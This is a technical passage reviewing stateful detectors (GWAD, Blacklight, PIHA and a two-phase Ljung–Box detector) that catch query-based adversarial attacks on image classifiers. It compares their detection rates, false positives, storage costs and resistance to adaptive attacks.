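Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the direction in which the queries move, not how similar they are. For three consecutive queries x₁, x₂ and x₃, they define delta similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

DS = cos(x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂)

It is 0 for perpendicular changes and −1 if the second change exactly reverses the first.

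An idealised block attack can produce only three values. Suppose the attacker's best image is b, and three consecutive proposals add the changes s₁, s₂ and s₃. The changes have the same l2 norm a, and their blocks don't overlap, so any two changes are perpendicular.

If the attacker rejects the first two proposals, the queries are b + s₁, b + s₂ and b + s₃. The successive changes are s₂ − s₁ and s₃ − s₂. Their dot product is −a², because only s₂ appears in both, with opposite signs. Each change has length √2 × a, so the cosine is −a² / (2a²) = −0.5. The same method gives the cosine in the other cases.

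| First proposal | Second proposal | First change | Second change | Delta similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rejected | rejected | s₂ − s₁ | s₃ − s₂ | −0.5 |
| accepted | rejected | s₂ | s₃ − s₂ | −1/√2 ≈ −0.71 |
| rejected | accepted | s₂ − s₁ | s₃ | 0 |
| accepted | accepted | s₂ | s₃ | 0 |

The third decision doesn't matter, because all three queries have already been sent. Real Square Attacks would give less exact values, because about a quarter of randomly placed pairs of 50-pixel squares overlap on a 224-pixel image, and the squares vary in how much they change the image.

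Three unrelated photographs also give about −0.5 on average, by similar algebra, so the average alone can't identify an attack. But the spread differs. According to the supplement to *Mind the Gap*, values from CIFAR-10 photographs have a mean of −0.49 and a standard deviation of about 0.39, whereas values from attacks cluster in narrow peaks.

The detector, called GWAD, collects the latest 256 values in a histogram and passes it to a small neural network. Its training data covered six attacks: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, the random-noise attack, SimBA, Sign-OPT and Sign-Flip. GWAD detected more than 99% of the histograms from each attack on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It also detected two attacks that were not in its training data.

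The Square Attack is not among the six attacks GWAD learned, but GWAD would probably still raise an alarm, even if it named the wrong attack. It has learned peaks at two of the values that a block attack should produce. The supplement derives −0.5 for HopSkipJump and −0.71 for the random-noise attack, because independent noise patterns are almost perpendicular to each other, as separate blocks are. The only direct evidence is a test of an adapted Square Attack, which succeeded 5% of the time against GWAD.

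### Adding the scores

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) describes a two-phase detector that first looks for similar queries and then checks how the classifier's scores change over time. The first phase hashes randomly chosen windows, much as Blacklight does, and sorts similar queries into groups. It needs only a weak match, so it also collects many harmless images.

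The second phase examines any group of at least 15 queries. It takes the class that the model predicted for the first image and lists that class's score for every image in the group. A statistical test, the Ljung–Box test, then checks whether each score depends on the ones before it. For a single step back, the test calculates

Q = n(n + 2) × r² / (n − 1)

where n is the number of scores and r is the correlation between each score and the next. Suppose the "cat" score falls by the same amount in each of 15 queries. Then r is 0.8 and Q is about 11.7. A value this high would occur by chance about six times in 10,000 if the scores were independent. The detector raises an alarm when that probability is below 2.5%.

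The scores in a real block attack fall less smoothly, because rejected proposals often raise the score. But the attacker builds every query on the best image so far, whose score keeps falling, so the sequence still trends downward. The service can run this test even if it tells customers only the label, because it has the scores itself.

Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 harmless camera stills. They tested the Square Attack, SimBA, the Boundary Attack and two versions of HopSkipJump. The table gives the ImageNet results.

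| | Square Attack: true positive rate | False positive rate | Average of five attacks: true positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Two-phase detector | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Lee and colleagues report a false positive rate of at most 0.06, but that is an average, and the rate reached 0.09 in the Boundary Attack test. They also set the detector's thresholds using the Square Attack, so its perfect score on that attack was expected. The results for the other four attacks are better evidence that the method generalises.

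Blacklight's reported false positive rate of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with other tests. If this is the share of harmless images flagged, Blacklight must have flagged at least 19% of the ordinary photographs, even if it flagged every camera still. Its developers found a rate of 0.37% on a million ImageNet pictures. Lee and colleagues at one point define the false positive rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, which could explain the gap. The two-phase detector did better than Blacklight under either definition, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

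The scores of successive camera frames could also depend on each other, for instance when a lorry slowly approaches. Shuffling the stills in the main test would have hidden this dependence. In a second test, Lee and colleagues kept the stills in order, and the detector raised no alarm on any of 100 sequences. Those stills came from only a few camera feeds, so a test on more varied video would be useful.

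### Harmless images that look alike

A fixed camera produces near-copies like those in a block attack, because the background stays the same while a small area changes. The table shows the share of harmless images flagged in tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues (first row) and by Park and colleagues (other rows).

| Harmless images | Blacklight | PIHA | Newer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in YouTube videos | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% (query provenance) |
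| Successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% (GWAD) |
| Infrared images from aircraft | 16.92% | – | 1.29% (GWAD) |
| Road scenes | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% (GWAD) |

The Blacklight paper had reported only 1.74% on the same collection of YouTube videos after removing identical frames. Those frames made up less than 6% of the total, so removing them explains only a small part of the difference.

GWAD's high rate on film frames may come from camera noise. When almost nothing moves, successive frames differ mainly by this random noise. The noise in different frames is nearly perpendicular, so the values should cluster around −0.5, as they do when an attacker rejects one block after another. The two-phase detector could help here, because noise doesn't steadily lower the score of the correct class.

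### Accounts, storage and privacy

A detector that combines all customers' queries can recognise an attack spread over several accounts. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested their detector on four attacks running at once. It flagged 97% of the attack queries when all four attacks altered the same picture and 94% when they altered different ones.

Combining accounts disrupts GWAD, which depends on the order of the queries. If an unrelated photograph arrives between two attack queries, the changes to and from it are almost exactly opposite, and the delta similarity is close to −1. With ten harmless images for every attack query, GWAD detected almost nothing. Park and colleagues added a filter that reduces each image to a small outline drawing and passes the image to GWAD only if its outline resembles a recent one. This raised the detection rate above 99% again.

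A shared history also has to be fast to search. With a million CIFAR-10 images in the history, Stateful Detection takes 12 seconds to check a new query, while Blacklight takes 4 to 8 milliseconds. A Blacklight fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, so a million of them fit into about 2 gigabytes. A service that received 300 million images a day would need about 480 gigabytes to store one day's fingerprints. Li, Shan and colleagues propose clearing the database every day or two. The query provenance detector keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups in memory and moves the rest to disk.

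Keeping customers' pictures is also a privacy risk, which is one reason Chen, Carlini and Wagner store encodings. Hashes are safer still, because they are hard to turn back into a picture. But a shared database of hashes can still reveal that two customers submitted the same photograph.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to the detector have defeated detectors that rely only on similarity between queries. Developers of newer detectors argue that a whole sequence of queries is harder to disguise than a single close match, and their tests so far support this. Adapted versions of six attacks had an average success rate of 4% against Li, Zhang and colleagues' detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. Adapted Square Attacks succeeded in 5% of cases against GWAD, 96% against Blacklight and 100% against PIHA.

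Lee and colleagues kept the random choices in their first phase secret from the attacker. No adapted attack succeeded against that phase within 50,000 queries, while up to 55% succeeded against Blacklight on ImageNet. The tests used only 20 images per dataset, so the true success rate against the first phase could be more than 10%.

These results are encouraging, but all three comparisons used adapted attacks from earlier work aimed at similarity detectors. An attack designed for the newer detectors might do better.

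### Are ten queries enough to detect an attack?

Ten queries are enough for Blacklight and PIHA, which needed only two to detect the Square Attack. Li, Shan and colleagues also simulated short attacks by taking ten evenly spaced queries from longer ones. Blacklight detected every shortened Parsimonious attack, 95% of the random-noise attacks that use scores and 91% of the HopSkipJump attacks, but only 48% of the Boundary Attacks and 31% of the noise attacks that use only labels. Evenly spaced queries differ from each other more than consecutive ones, so a real ten-query block attack should be at least as easy to detect.

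The detectors that use more than similarity have too little data after ten queries. The graph detector analyses only groups of more than 15 queries. The two-phase detector needs at least 15, and on average it took 20 to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Ten queries give GWAD only eight values. The shortest sequence in GWAD's published tests had 16 queries, which was enough to detect all the HopSkipJump attacks and 99.4% of the Sign-Flip attacks, but the paper gives no false positive rate for sequences that short.

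This limit affected the results on CIFAR-10, where the adapted Square Attack succeeded on 20% of images against Li, Zhang and colleagues' detector. They explain that the attack can succeed within ten queries on some images, too soon for their detector to respond.

A service could combine both kinds of detector by immediately withholding answers to near-copies of earlier queries, then using the slower analysis to decide whether to restore access. This would stop most short attacks, but it would also delay answers to a customer whose fixed camera sends nearly identical images. If the service answers first and analyses later, it may still identify the attacker, but only after the attacker has obtained the wrong label they wanted.

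Comparing queries cannot detect an attack that succeeds on its first query, as transfer attacks and the Square Attack's stripes sometimes do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend combining stateful detection with adversarial training.
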